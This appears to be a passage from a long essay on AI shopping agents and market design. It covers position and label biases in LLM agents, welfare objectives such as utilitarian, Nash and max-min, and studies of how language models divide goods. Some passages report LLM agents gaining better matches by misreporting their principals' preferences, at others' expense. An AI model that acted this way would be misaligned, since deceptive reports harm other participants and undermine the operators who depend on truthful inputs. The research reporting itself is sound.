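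The participants in Project Deal gave little sign of noticing which model they had. They rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06, on a scale from 1 to 7 where 4 meant fair to both sides. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their result with Opus higher and 11 their result with Haiku. Chance alone would put Opus ahead by at least this much about one time in six, so this is weak evidence that they could tell the difference. Anthropic concludes that people with worse agents may not realise they are losing out. A few dollars may also have mattered less to these employees than which objects they took home.

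### Choices that depend on the page

Moving a product down a shop's page doesn't change how much a person wants it. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) tested whether it changes what an agent chooses. They built a mock shop that displayed eight similar products in two rows of four and asked an agent to pick one for a typical buyer. They shuffled the positions, attached labels at random, and varied prices, ratings and review counts.

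Allouah and colleagues then fitted a standard model of choice, in which each product has a score and the agent's chance of picking it is proportional to e raised to that score. With Claude Sonnet 4, a place in the top row added 1.224 to the score, while a price increase lowered it by 1.623 times the change in the logarithm of the price. Multiplying the price by e^(1.224/1.623) ≈ 2.13 therefore cancels the advantage of the top row. According to this model, the agent would be as likely to choose a lamp at nearly $60 in the top row as the same lamp at $28 in the bottom row. Taken literally, revealed preference implies that the principal, who never sees the page, would pay more than $30 extra to have the lamp listed one row higher.

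Labels also affected which products the agents chose. Adding an "Overall Pick" label to a product with a 10% chance of selection raised that chance to 24% with Claude Sonnet 4, 20% with GPT-4.1 and 43% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. A "Sponsored" label lowered it from 10% to between 8% and 9%.

Following a shop's recommendation can make sense, because real shops often put better products at the top and recommend things that buyers like. The agents couldn't know that these labels were random. But this can't fully explain their choices, because GPT-4.1 favoured the first column while Claude Sonnet 4 favoured the middle two, and they can't both be right about where shops put their best products. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference. Position also mattered when they received a plain ranked list of product data instead of a web page.

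These were 2025 models, and later ones may have different biases, which is a problem for anyone who wants to correct for them. When Gemini 2.5 Flash went from preview to official release, its preference moved from the bottom row to the top. An operator still using the old correction would have made its estimates worse.

The operator can measure position effects by shuffling the results of a small share of searches, though some buyers will then get a worse order. But shuffling won't remove a model's tendency to favor particular products. With positions shuffled and the same generic instructions, Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45% of the time, while the other two models chose it about 25% of the time. No principal had expressed any view about watches. If many people switched from one model to another, sales of that watch could change sharply, and anyone reading the sales data would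 see what looked like a change in public taste.

In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) could measure the harm from bad choices because they invented the customers and knew exactly what each one wanted. In one simulated market, agents ordered meals from restaurants' agents. A meal was worth twice the average price of its dishes if it included every dish and amenity the customer needed, and nothing otherwise. Utility was that value minus the price paid. If the dishes cost $11 on average, a suitable meal is worth $22. Buying it for $10 leaves the customer $12 better off, while paying $9 at a restaurant without the outdoor seating they needed leaves them $9 worse off. As with the dim lamp, the two purchases would look almost the same in the sales record.

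All the models were biased towards the first offer they received. Bansal and colleagues put the resulting advantage of fast replies over quality at 10 to 30 times. A restaurant that won customers this way would seem popular only because its server replied quickly.

Revealed preference also requires that B was really an option when the agent chose A. Most models contacted only a small share of the restaurants a search returned, so their choices contain little information about the rest. When searches returned 100 results instead of 3, customers' total welfare fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning, and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4. When Bansal and colleagues gave the agents the three best matches directly, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible result. An agent's choices are therefore better evidence of what its principal wants when the search is good,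 and the operator usually controls the search.

### When people's own choices mislead

Even a perfectly faithful agent conveys only what its principal would choose. The philosopher and economist Amartya Sen argued for decades that choice and welfare are different. In *Rational Fools* (1977), he distinguished sympathy, where another person's good fortune makes you better off, from commitment, where you act on a principle even if doing so makes you worse off.

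One seller in Project Deal told his agent that he didn't want his coworkers to think of him as a haggler, and that he hoped to help them take up hobbies. A low price would look the same in the data whether he charged it because helping them makes him happy or because he thinks it wrong to profit from colleagues. In the first case, the price still reflects his welfare. In the second, he may be worse off for charging so little, and the price understates how much he values his belongings.

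Sen also showed that apparently inconsistent choices can be sensible. A polite guest leaves the last apple in the bowl but takes one if there are two. The second apple changes the guest's choice between an apple and nothing, which looks inconsistent to anyone who doesn't know about manners. Sen also objected that people who have had very little for a long time learn to want little. An agent that relies on such a person's past orders will bid modestly and win modest things, which then become part of the order history that guides its later bids.

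In *Beyond Revealed Preference* (2009), Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel tried to preserve choice as evidence of welfare. They separate the options from the "ancillary conditions", which are features of the situation, such as the order of a list, that can affect a choice but shouldn't affect how good the options are. Option A counts as better than option B only if the person never chooses B when both are available, whatever the conditions. If the choice changes with the conditions, the method doesn't rank the two options. The analyst can rank more pairs by discarding choices for which there is separate evidence of a mistake, such as misunderstanding the price.

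Applied to money, this method gives a range. A buyer who would pay up to $30 for a lamp at the top of the page and $22 for the same lamp lower down values it at somewhere between the two. If the seller's cost is $18, the trade produces a surplus of between $4 and $12, so it is worth making. If the cost is $25, the surplus lies between −$3 and $5, and the method can't determine whether the trade is worth making. Somebody also has to decide which conditions are irrelevant. Bernheim and Rangel also had people's own choices in mind, and an agent that picks the most-reviewed lamp under all conditions would meet their criteria whether or not the buyer prefers that lamp.

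Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, studied a platform whose only goal is its users' welfare, but which can observe only how much they use it. In their model, one part of a user's mind judges whether a visit is worthwhile, while another impulsively keeps using the platform. In a simplified version with invented numbers, the first video is worth 12 to the user, later ones are worth nothing, and each video takes time worth 1.

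| Chance of carrying on after each video | Average number watched | Value of the visit to the user |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 10 |
| 80% | 5 | 7 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 |
| 95% | 20 | −8 |

As the platform moves down the first three rows, viewing rises fivefold and the user loses most of the benefit. At 95%, a user who can foresee how the visit will go never opens the app, so viewing falls from 10 videos to none without any earlier sign of trouble. Use and welfare could rise together if the platform made the later videos worth watching, but a count of videos wouldn't distinguish this from the harmful case.

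Agents could help here by carrying out decisions that people made calmly, such as a monthly limit on clothes. But an agent that imitates its principal's order history will also imitate purchases made on impulse at one in the morning, without the delay that sometimes gives people time to reconsider.

### What a bid cannot measure

Now assume each agent is faithful and its principal has thought carefully. Two people want the last seat on a train. One bids $100 and the other $40, but an extra dollar is worth 1 unit of welfare to the first person and 4 units to the second, who is much poorer. The seat is therefore worth 100 × 1 = 100 units to the first and 40 × 4 = 160 to the second. An auction gives the seat to the first person, which maximizes total surplus but not welfare.

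A person's bid for an item is the welfare they would get from it divided by the welfare they would get from a dollar. Someone who would get 160 units of welfare from the item and 4 from a dollar bids $40, as does someone for whom the numbers are 40 and 1. No amount of data on bids can distinguish these two people, so the welfare each gets from a dollar has to be estimated from something else. A common assumption is that the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to income, so someone on $25,000 gets four times as much from it as someone on $100,000. The British Treasury's *Green Book* (2022), a guide to evaluating public projects, assumes a somewhat faster decline, which would make the ratio about six.

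The usual defence of measuring welfare in money is that the winner could compensate the loser. The poorer bidder's $40 bid implies that she would be equally happy with the seat or with $40. If the richer bidder took the seat and paid her $40, she would gain 160 units, the same as if she had got the seat for free, and he would be $60 better off. In an ordinary auction, though, he pays the seller and she gets nothing.

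Poorer principals may also have weaker agents. In Project Deal, Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers an average of $24.18, compared with $18.63 when both agents were Opus, although the items differed between the two groups. Even if everyone had the same budget in a special currency, their bids couldn't be used to compare one person's welfare with another's.

### What better evidence costs

The simplest remedy is a longer interview. The average participant in Project Deal took part in about 5.4 deals, counting each deal for both people involved. If participants' time was worth $30 an hour, another ten minutes would cost each of them $5, or less than a dollar per deal. The extra time would be worthwhile if it improved the average deal by a dollar, which seems plausible when missing information is the main problem. It would not be worthwhile for a single cheap purchase.

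Instructions do have some effect. When Allouah and colleagues told agents to ignore position and prioritize price, the agents became much more sensitive to price and less influenced by the shop's endorsement, though some position effects remained. But a detailed profile can also hurt its owner. A seller who learns the most a buyer will pay can charge exactly that, and an agent lent by the platform may pass the figure to the operator. People may not be frank with their agents either. Sellers in Project Deal who wanted aggressive bargaining named asking prices about $26 higher on average. They may have owned better things, or they may have inflated their prices in the interview as a bargaining tactic.

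An agent can also ask its principal when it isn't sure. A single question would have prevented the second snowboard purchase. The agent should ask if the chance of a mistake times the loss from it exceeds the value of the attention the question takes up. If the agent thinks there is a 30% chance of picking the wrong lamp, and the wrong lamp would leave its principal $7 worse off, the expected loss is $2.10. That justifies a question that takes up a dollar's worth of her attention. If the wrong lamp would leave her at most 50 cents worse off, the expected loss is at most 15 cents and the agent should just buy one.

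This rule works only if the agent can judge realistically how likely it is to be wrong, and the agents in Visa's shopping test often asked too few questions. Questions also take time, during which someone else may buy the lamp, and a person who gets twenty of them a day will soon approve everything without reading. Hadfield and Koh treat the choice between filling a gap in someone's preferences and deferring to them as an open design question.

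Buyers' reports after a purchase can reveal other mistakes. A month after the lamp arrives, the operator can ask the buyer whether she uses it and whether she would buy it again at that price. Her answer could show that the lamp is too dim or that she regrets buying it on impulse. But this information comes late, and people who reply may differ from those who don't. In Project Deal, whose participants were colleagues of the researchers, only 52 of 69 finished the survey.

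The fairness ratings of 4.05 and 4.06 point to a further limit. A buyer can tell that her lamp is dim, but not what a better agent would have paid for it. To detect overpayment, the operator has to compare prices for similar items across agents, or show principals the results different agents would have got and ask them to rank those results.

Distributional weights adjust for a dollar being worth more to some people than to others. The operator could multiply the poorer bidder's $40 by 4, so it counts as 160 and beats 100. In an auction where the winner pays the lowest bid that would still have won, she would pay $25. She could then sell the seat to the richer bidder for up to $100. Both would come out ahead, but the seller would get $25 instead of the $40 an ordinary auction would have brought. Every trader would also have a reason to pose as poor or borrow a poor person's account.

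It is safer to use the weights to compare market rules than to adjust bids. Suppose a new fee costs richer buyers $100 in total and saves poorer buyers $40. With a weight of 4 on poorer buyers' dollars, the operator can count that as a gain of 60 units (4 × 40 − 100). The operator needs only rough estimates of income by group, and no individual gains much by lying. Because the weight of 4 is partly an ethical judgement, the operator should publish it and show whether a weight of 2 would change the decision.

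### The case for trusting bids anyway

Most of these remedies let somebody overrule a choice. An analyst decides that the order in which options were listed shouldn't matter, a platform decides that purchases made at one in the morning don't count, or an official decides that one person's dollar is worth four of another's. The person who made the choice may have had a reason that none of them can see. For example, a lamp that is too dim for drawing may have been bought for a child's bedroom. A platform also earns fees, so its judgment of what is good for its customers isn't impartial.

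Bids have practical advantages too. They exist for every trade, and they can change on the day someone's needs change. People also have a reason not to exaggerate them, because someone who bids $200 for a lamp may have to pay, while someone who tells a survey it is worth $200 to them loses nothing. Bids also seem to be the least paternalistic evidence an operator has, which is a good reason to start from them.

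The argument is strongest for choices that people make themselves. If an agent picks a lamp because it was in the top row, overruling the pick doesn't disrespect the buyer, who never made it. The $30 limit she set is much better evidence of what she wants, even if she shaded it a little for bargaining, and so is a purchase she approved after seeing the alternatives. An operator could mark which terms of each order came from the buyer and which the agent filled in, and rely less on the agent's terms. For example, it would trust her limit and her Friday deadline more than her agent's opinion that the lamp was bright enough. If she returns the lamp or says she wouldn't buy it again, the operator can discount the original bid on her authority, without its own theory of what is good for her.

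## Combining individual welfare: total, Nash and worst-off objectives

Even an operator that knows what each principal gets from every outcome has to compare outcomes that favour different people. A welfare function does this by turning everyone's utilities into one number, and the operator picks the outcome with the highest number. If n principals have utilities u₁, u₂, …, uₙ, the three most common welfare functions are:

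- utilitarian: u₁ + u₂ + … + uₙ
- Nash: u₁ × u₂ × … × uₙ
- max-min: the lowest of u₁, u₂, …, uₙ

The Nash function is named after the mathematician John Nash, who used it in a 1950 paper on bargaining. The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, so maximising the product is the same as maximising log u₁ + log u₂ + … + log uₙ.

### Twelve hours of computing time

Suppose an operator has 12 hours on a fast computer to give away, and agents for a film studio, a lab and a school all ask for them. An hour is worth 6 units of utility to the studio, 3 to the lab and 2 to the school. For now, assume that a unit means the same for all three.

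The utilitarian objective gives every hour to the studio, because an hour adds 6 to utility there and less anywhere else. The Nash objective depends on proportional gains. When each has 4 hours, a fifth would raise utility by a quarter for any of them, whether from 24 or from 8, so the equal split is best. Max-min gives time to whoever has the lowest utility until all three reach 12, which takes 2 hours for the studio, 4 for the lab and 6 for the school.

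All three objectives belong to a family with one adjustable number, α, which Virtamo sets out in *Fairness*, a set of lecture notes on sharing the capacity of a network. The operator adds up this quantity over all principals:

u^(1−α) / (1−α)

With α = 0, this is the sum of utilities. At α = 1 the formula would divide by zero, so the logarithm replaces it, which gives the Nash objective. As α grows without limit, the best split approaches the max-min one. If the lab has twice the school's utility, an extra unit of utility for the lab counts 1/2^α as much as one for the school, which is half as much at α = 1 and a quarter at α = 2.

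| α | Objective | Hours (studio, lab, school) | Utilities | Total | Share of maximum total lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Utilitarian | 12, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 | 72 | 0% |
| ½ | | 6.5, 3.3, 2.2 | 39.3, 9.8, 4.4 | 53.5 | 26% |
| 1 | Nash | 4, 4, 4 | 24, 12, 8 | 44 | 39% |
| 2 | | 2.9, 4.1, 5.0 | 17.4, 12.3, 10.0 | 39.7 | 45% |
| ∞ | Max-min | 2, 4, 6 | 12, 12, 12 | 36 | 50% |

### The price of fairness

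The last column shows the price of fairness, the share of the maximum total utility lost under a fair split. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2011) introduced the term in *The Price of Fairness* and proved upper limits on it. If each of n principals would get the same utility from having everything, the loss is at most 1 − (2√n − 1)/n under the Nash objective and 1 − 4n/(n + 1)² under max-min. These limits are 25% and 36% for four principals, and 81% and 96% for a hundred. *Tight bounds for the price of fairness* (2025) discusses when the worst cases reach the limits. The studio, the lab and the school would get 72, 36 and 24 from having everything, so the limits don't apply, and their losses exceed them.

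When some principals benefit far more than others, the Nash objective can lose almost all of the achievable total welfare. If a thousand principals share the computer and only one has any serious use for it, that one still gets only a thousandth of the time. *Pareto-Efficient Multi-Buyer Mechanisms* (2026) proves a similar result for a seller facing many buyers, where the Nash solution can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the best total welfare.

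A fair split can still be the better choice if people would reject the efficient one. Bertsimas and colleagues describe proposals for managing air traffic that were expected to cut the cost of delays dramatically. Most remain unused, apparently because some airlines would be worse off than under current practice. The Nash split of the 12 hours keeps 61% of the possible benefit, so it is better than an efficient split that people reject.

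### Harsanyi's case for the sum

The economist John Harsanyi gave two arguments for adding utilities. In the first, from 1953, you choose a rule without knowing who you will be, with an equal chance of being anyone. In the computer example, the utilitarian rule gives you an expected utility of 72/3 = 24, compared with 14.7 under Nash and 12 under max-min. A rational chooser who maximises expected utility therefore picks the utilitarian rule, despite a two-in-three chance of getting nothing.

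Harsanyi's utilities already include any dislike of risk, so this looks reckless mostly because it assumes that the studio's twelfth hour is as useful as its first. If utility instead rises with the square root of hours, so that four times the hours bring only twice the utility, the utilitarian split is about 8.8, 2.2 and 1.0 hours. An operator that finds the utilitarian answer absurd should check its utility estimates before it changes its objective.

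The other argument is a theorem from 1955. It assumes that each person's choices between risky prospects, and society's, satisfy the standard axioms of expected utility, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever everyone in it is. It follows that society's choices maximise a weighted sum of individual utilities.

Peter Diamond attacked the assumption about society in 1967. Suppose two labs want a single indivisible slot that is worth 36 to either of them. The expected sum is 36 whether the operator picks a lab or tosses a coin, so a utilitarian has no reason to toss one. Most people think the coin toss is fairer. The Nash objective is also higher with the coin toss if the operator applies it to expected utilities, because 18 × 18 is more than 36 × 0. Diamond's objection seems right about single allocations, but it matters less in a market where both labs will be back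 tomorrow. The theorem also doesn't specify the weights, so the operator can't use it to decide how to trade the lab's utility against the school's.

### Comparing one person's utility with another's

A person's choices, including their bids, can't show whether a gain matters more to them than to someone else. Lionel Robbins concluded in 1932 that economists had no scientific basis for such comparisons.

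Suppose the operator expresses the studio's utility in units twice as large, so an hour counts as 3 instead of 6, but nothing else about the studio changes. Under the utilitarian objective, an hour now adds the same amount to the total whether it goes to the studio or the lab, and max-min gives the studio 3.4 hours instead of 2. The Nash split is still 4 hours each, because halving one factor halves the product for every possible split and leaves their order the same. The price of fairness also depends on the units, dropping from 39% to 11% for the same Nash split.

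The Nash objective needs a starting point for each person, usually what they would have without an agreement, and it multiplies the gains above that point. So far, every starting point has been zero. If the lab could get a utility of 12 from another supplier, the Nash split becomes 2.7 hours for the studio, 6.7 for the lab and 2.7 for the school. An operator that chooses Nash to avoid disputes over units will still have to settle the starting points, and every agent has a reason to invent a generous rival offer.

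People routinely compare welfare, as when parents decide which child needs new shoes more. Maximizing the sum requires comparing how much each participant gains, while max-min requires comparing how well off each one is. Both comparisons are rough, but that is often enough, because an operator seldom needs to know whether an hour helps the studio three times as much as the school or only twice as much.

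### Nash's axioms

Nash derived his objective from four conditions on a reasonable bargain. The bargain should waste nothing, treat people in identical positions identically, not depend on the units of anyone's utility, and stay the same when unchosen options are removed.

The first three conditions are enough to solve the 12-hour problem. Since units don't matter, the operator can rescale everyone's utility until an hour is worth 1 to each of them. The three are then in identical positions, so they get equal shares, and since no hours are wasted, each gets 4. The fourth condition extends this result to asymmetric problems. For example, if the school's software can't use more than 5 hours, each still gets 4. Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky objected in 1975 that the solution should also depend on the best result each person could hope for, which the 5-hour cap lowers for the school.

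*The Unreasonable Fairness of Maximum Nash Welfare* (Caragiannis, Kurokawa and colleagues, 2019) describes another property that holds when goods are divisible. If the operator moves from the Nash split to any other, the winners' percentage gains add up to no more than the losers' percentage losses. Giving everything to the studio raises its utility by 200% and lowers the lab's and the school's by 100% each. Moving to the max-min split lowers the studio's utility by 50% and raises the school's by 50%.

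The axioms are more convincing as an account of bargaining than of justice. The lab gets 6.7 hours because it can walk away, and a school with no alternative gets less for that reason. This objection doesn't apply when all the starting points are zero, as when the operator owns the only computer.

### Rawls and the worst-off

The philosopher John Rawls used a thought experiment like Harsanyi's in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and reached a different conclusion. He denied that people choosing the basic rules of their society could assign probabilities to the positions they might occupy. He argued that, with so much at stake, they would choose rules that make the worst position as good as possible and reject any rule they couldn't honestly promise to live under if they lost out.

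Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anyone who always guarded against the worst case could never cross a road. His objection also applies to the computer example. If a hobbyist who gets 0.1 units of utility per hour joins, max-min gives the hobbyist 10.9 of the 12 hours, and everyone else's utility, including the school's, falls from 12 to about 1.1. The Nash objective would give the hobbyist 3 hours, and the utilitarian one none.

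Rawls has a good defence, but it doesn't help an operator much. He meant his principle for a society's main institutions, and he measured how people fare by things such as income and opportunities over a lifetime. The hobbyist may be wealthy, for example, so being worst off in one market is weak evidence of being badly off. Applying max-min to each allocation therefore needs a justification other than Rawls.

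Max-min also has a technical flaw: it ignores everyone above the bottom. Suppose the school can use only 3 hours, so its utility can't exceed 6. Giving the school 3 hours, the studio 1 and the lab 2 then satisfies max-min, even if the other 6 hours go to waste. Leximin fixes this by raising the lowest utility as far as possible, then the second lowest, and so on. Here it gives the school 3 hours, the studio 3 and the lab 6, so the studio and the lab each have a utility of 18. *EFX Exists for Three Agents* (2020) cites a proposal that used leximin to allocate unused classrooms in California's public schools to charter schools. But leximin still puts the hobbyist's tiny gains first.

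### Envy and equal budgets

Tomašev and colleagues propose equal-budget auctions, which count as fair if nobody would swap their bundle for anyone else's. Ronald Dworkin called this the envy test. Only the Nash split passes it. The utilitarian split fails because the lab and the school would both rather have the studio's hours, and the max-min split fails because the studio would swap its 2 hours for the school's 6.

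An equal-budget market produces that split without anyone calculating a product. Suppose each of the three principals gets one token that can't be used for anything else. With 12 hours for sale, the price settles at a quarter of a token per hour, and each principal buys 4 hours. Caragiannis and colleagues explain that, for any number of divisible goods, the equal-budget outcomes are exactly the allocations that maximise the Nash product, as long as each person's values add up across goods. These allocations are also free of envy, because everyone could have afforded anyone else's bundle and chose their own.

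Dworkin preferred equal resources to equal welfare because he thought people should bear the cost of their own expensive tastes. Max-min gives the school the most hours because the school gets the least from each hour. If the school simply prefers very demanding software, the extra hours subsidize an expensive taste. But if it gets little from an hour because its pupils have disabilities that make the work slower, an equal split of 4 hours each seems stingy. Dworkin saw this problem and added a form of insurance against disability to his auction, so an operator that copies only the auction leaves out the part that deals with need.

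### When the goods can't be split

Most things that agents trade come in whole units, so an envy-free allocation may not exist, as when two people want a single lamp. A common substitute is envy-freeness up to one good, which allows one person to envy another only if removing a single item from the other's bundle would end the envy. Caragiannis and colleagues proved that when a bundle's value is the sum of its items' values, maximising the Nash product always achieves this and leaves no way to make someone better off without making someone else worse off.

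To prove this, suppose the lab envies the school's bundle, and would still envy it without the item whose value to the lab is highest relative to its value to the school. Giving the lab that item would raise the lab's utility by a larger factor than it would reduce the school's. The product would go up, so it can't have been at its maximum.

Spliddit, a free website for dividing goods, adopted the Nash rule in 2016. A user had tested its old algorithm on three people and five equally valuable items, and asked why it gave one person three items and the others one each. The old algorithm guaranteed everyone a minimum and then maximised the total value, but because the items were equally valuable, the total was the same however the rest were divided. The Nash rule maximises the product instead, so it gives two, two and one, since 2 × 2 × 1 is more than 3 × 1 × 1.

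No other welfare function can guarantee this. In *Characterizing Maximum Nash Welfare*, Celine, Suksompong and Teh (2026) considered every rule that maximises a continuous, increasing function of people's utilities. They proved that none of these rules, except the Nash rule and its equivalents, can guarantee even envy-freeness up to k goods, however large k is. In the computer example, if hours come in whole units, max-min leaves the studio envying the school until 4 of the school's hours are removed. With 1,200 hours to share, 400 would have to be removed. The theorem is about worst cases, though. When utilities are whole numbers, Celine and colleagues show that a different rule also keeps envy within one good and sometimes yields a higher total.

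When goods can't be divided and there are fewer goods than people, someone always gets nothing, so the Nash product is zero for every allocation. *Fair Division of Indivisible Items* (2025) gives the usual remedy, which is to maximise first the number of people who get something and then the product of their utilities. Finding the best allocation can also take a very long time. Caragiannis and colleagues solved cases with 50 people and 150 goods in under 30 seconds and suggested that their rule was arguably the ultimate solution. *Fair Division* (2020) calls that claim a little strong, because the problem belongs to a class with no known fast method for every case. Thirty seconds is acceptable for dividing an inheritance but far too slow for agents that trade many times a second.

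### Each objective rewards a different lie

So far we have assumed that the operator knows the numbers 6, 3 and 2. In practice, agents report these numbers, and each objective gives at least one agent a reason to misreport.

| Objective | False report | Liar's hours | True score on that objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian | The lab claims 7 per hour | 0 → 12 | 72 → 36 |
| Max-min | The studio claims 3 per hour | 2 → 3.4 | 12 → 10.3 |
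| Nash | The studio opens two accounts | 4 → 6 | 2,304 → 1,944 |

The utilitarian objective rewards exaggeration. The studio can claim 8 to beat the lab's 7, and without payments nothing limits how high the claims can go. Max-min rewards agents for understating how much they benefit. As the studio's claim approaches zero, its share approaches all 12 hours. Opening a second account also works under max-min, and gives the studio the same 3.4 hours as halving its claim.

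Under the Nash objective, a claim of 7 or 3 doesn't change the allocation, because the result doesn't depend on the units in which each agent reports value. But the objective counts each account as a separate participant, so the studio's two accounts get 3 hours each, and the lab and the school drop to 3 hours each. With ten accounts, the studio would get 10 of the 12 hours.

With more than one good, an agent can benefit from lying about its values under Nash too. Suppose only the studio and the lab are left to share a block of daytime hours and a block of night hours. Out of 100 points, the studio values the day block at 60 and the night block at 40, while the lab values them at 20 and 80. If both are honest, the studio gets the day, the lab gets the night, and their utilities are 60 and 80. If the studio claims 25 for the day and 75 for the night, the rule gives it the whole day block and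 a third of the night. Its true utility rises to about 73 and the lab's falls to about 53. The lie works because the studio pretends to prefer the night block, as the lab does, and the rule gives it part of the night to compensate for getting the day.

Simpler reports can remove the incentive to lie. Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues proved in *Fair Division with Binary Valuations* that if people can only say yes or no to each good, no group can gain by lying under a version of the Nash rule with fixed tie-breaking. But the operator then doesn't learn how much anyone wants each good, which is a serious drawback if one principal needs a good far more than another.

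Language models can find ways to gain by misreporting their preferences. In *Do Matching Mechanisms Work with LLM Agents?* (2026), agents who knew everyone's preferences took part in the Boston mechanism, which offers each place first to those who ranked it top. Agents that misreported their rankings often got better matches, partly by leaving others with worse ones. Misreporting was much less successful under a modified form of deferred acceptance.

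### Nash welfare in a test with shopping agents

Agents already have shared standards for using tools, making payments and proving who they are, but none of these determines who gets a scarce item (Aldridge 2026, *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI*). *Multi-Dimensional Matching* (Aldridge 2026) proposes a method based on Nash welfare. Each agent reports how much its principal cares about a few features, such as battery life or comfort. The algorithm finds the weighted mix of features that captures the most information about the products, scores every product and agent on it, and pairs the highest-scoring agents with the highest-scoring products. Each principal's starting point is the average value they place on the products, which is what they could expect from a random draw.

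In a simulated sale, ten agents competed for ten pairs of headphones. When all ten principals broadly wanted more of everything, only six of the products were above average on the algorithm's scale, so no assignment could leave everyone better off on that scale than a random draw would. For a second group, which included four principals with contrary tastes, the algorithm reached 99.1% of the maximum total utility but only 0.27% of the best possible Nash score.

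The 0.27% depends heavily on one person, a student on a budget who did worse than the average random draw. The student's gain was −9.55, but Aldridge counts any gain below 0.01 as 0.01 to keep the product above zero. With a floor of 0.0001, the score would have been a hundred times lower. An operator that tracks a Nash score should also look at the individual gains, because a single bad match can dominate the score.

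Aldridge also gives a concrete example of a profitable lie. In a market with two products, an honest agent gets one worth 6.041 to its principal, although the other is worth 6.378. If the agent understates its interest in one feature, it falls below its rival in the ranking and gets the more valuable product. In the headphone sale, a random search through 200,000 reports found one that raised the student's gain from −9.55 to 24.06. This lie did more to correct a bad match than to exploit anyone, but an agent able to find it could also find other lies.

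Across 100 random markets, the method did far better than random assignment but worse than letting agents take turns choosing in random order. The logarithm of its Nash score averaged 17.4, compared with 18.0 for taking turns and 20.0 for the assignment with the highest total utility. Taking turns also gives agents no reason to lie, since each picks the best item left. The new method is fast, and an operator can tell in advance when its guarantee fails, but taking turns would be the better choice for allocating ten headphones.

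### How language models divide things

An operator might instead ask a language model to divide things fairly, which leaves the choice of objective to the model. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro thousands of division problems. The models reached 92–94% of the maximum total utility, compared with 86% for the Nash rule. On a scale where 100% means envy-freeness up to one good, they averaged 17–36%, whereas the Nash rule always scores 100%. When the prompt asked only for fairness, the models' allocations were much like those that maximize total utility. The models came closest to a particular standard of fairness when the prompt stated it as a mathematical objective and left out the word "fair".

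Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, found that people given similar problems often chose the allocation that left everyone about equally happy, while models rarely did. But when GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had to pick the fairest option from a list, they consistently preferred the equal one. So an operator can change a model's objective by changing the format of the question.

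Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*, had 20 models hand out tasks to 12 recipients of unequal ability, treating each task as a benefit to whoever got it. They scored each model by multiplying a measure of equality by the return on the cost of the work, and concluded that most models lean utilitarian. In the paper's own baselines, giving each task to whoever had received the fewest scored 36.5 and random assignment scored 27.6. The best model scored 30.1, and 15 of the 20 scored below random assignment. All the models distributed tasks less equally than random assignment did, and none achieved 60% of the return of a simple efficiency rule. These results suggest that the models were poor utilitarians, since a committed one would have achieved a much higher return with that much inequality.

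Models seem stricter when they judge their own share. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) had people and models imagine they had just received part of a treasure. When asked whether their share was acceptable, people said yes 73% of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra 30%. The models nearly always accepted envy-free divisions. They mostly rejected divisions that were envy-free only up to one good, which people accepted about half the time. If an operator uses the Nash rule to divide whole items, agents could therefore reject shares that their principals would have accepted. Asking an agent whether it wants to swap, instead of whether its share is acceptable, makes it judge mainly by its own payoff.

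### Which objective suits which market

The utilitarian objective suits ordinary buying and selling, where the same principals come back often and their luck varies. Suppose the studio, the lab and the school take turns over three days valuing an hour at 6, 3 and 2. If all the hours each day go to whoever values them most, each principal ends up with 72. Nash splits each day give each of them 44, and max-min splits give 36. Payments also limit exaggeration. If the lab values an hour at 3 but claims 7, and has to pay the studio's 6 for each hour, it pays 72 for hours worth 36 to it. When value is measured in money, this objective becomes total surplus, which favours richer principals. A principal gains nothing by splitting into several accounts, which is an advantage where anyone can open an account.

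The Nash objective is better for sharing something that the principals have an equal claim to and don't pay for, such as a company's computing time or a building's meeting rooms. It doesn't require measuring their welfare in the same units, and equal budgets are easy to explain. The operator has to know who is behind each account, or it will give budgets to copies of the same agent. It should also apply the objective to monthly totals rather than to each day separately. In the three-day example, if principals could save tokens, each could buy the whole computer on their best day, and the Nash objective would then also give them 72 each.

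Leximin fits necessities, such as backup power for people who depend on medical equipment at home, where very low welfare is far worse than merely low welfare. The operator should measure need itself, for instance from the equipment's power rating, because agents that report their own need have an incentive to overstate it. It should also cap what any one person can receive, or somebody like the hobbyist could take the entire supply.

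Many markets are a mixture, and a floor is often a good compromise. Giving everyone 2 of the 12 hours and the remaining 6 to the studio produces utilities of 48, 6 and 4. The price of fairness is then 19%, half that of the Nash split, though the school gets half as much as it would under Nash. A floor also gives people a reason to stay just below the threshold that entitles them to it. Before choosing an objective, an operator can score its candidate rules with α at 0, 1 and 2. If the same rule scores best at all three values, the operator can adopt it without having to choose between Harsanyi and Rawls.

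## Turning the objective into market rules

Suppose the operator of the 12-hour computer decides to maximise total utility and writes that into its specification. The agents for the studio, the lab and the school still won't pursue that goal, because each of them works for its own principal. The operator can only choose rules, such as who may bid, what the winner pays and what everyone can see. The outcome is whatever equilibrium those rules lead to.

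*A Market-Oriented Programming Environment and its Application to Distributed Multicommodity Flow Problems* (1993) contains an early example. Software agents shipped cargo either directly to its destination or over a link they shared with other shippers. The link became more expensive as it filled up, and no shipper took account of the cost it imposed on the others. In equilibrium, each sent 2.86 units over the link, so they overused it even though every agent worked as designed. The usual remedy is to change the rules, for example by giving the link an owner with a reason to use it efficiently.

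### Auctions in which honesty pays

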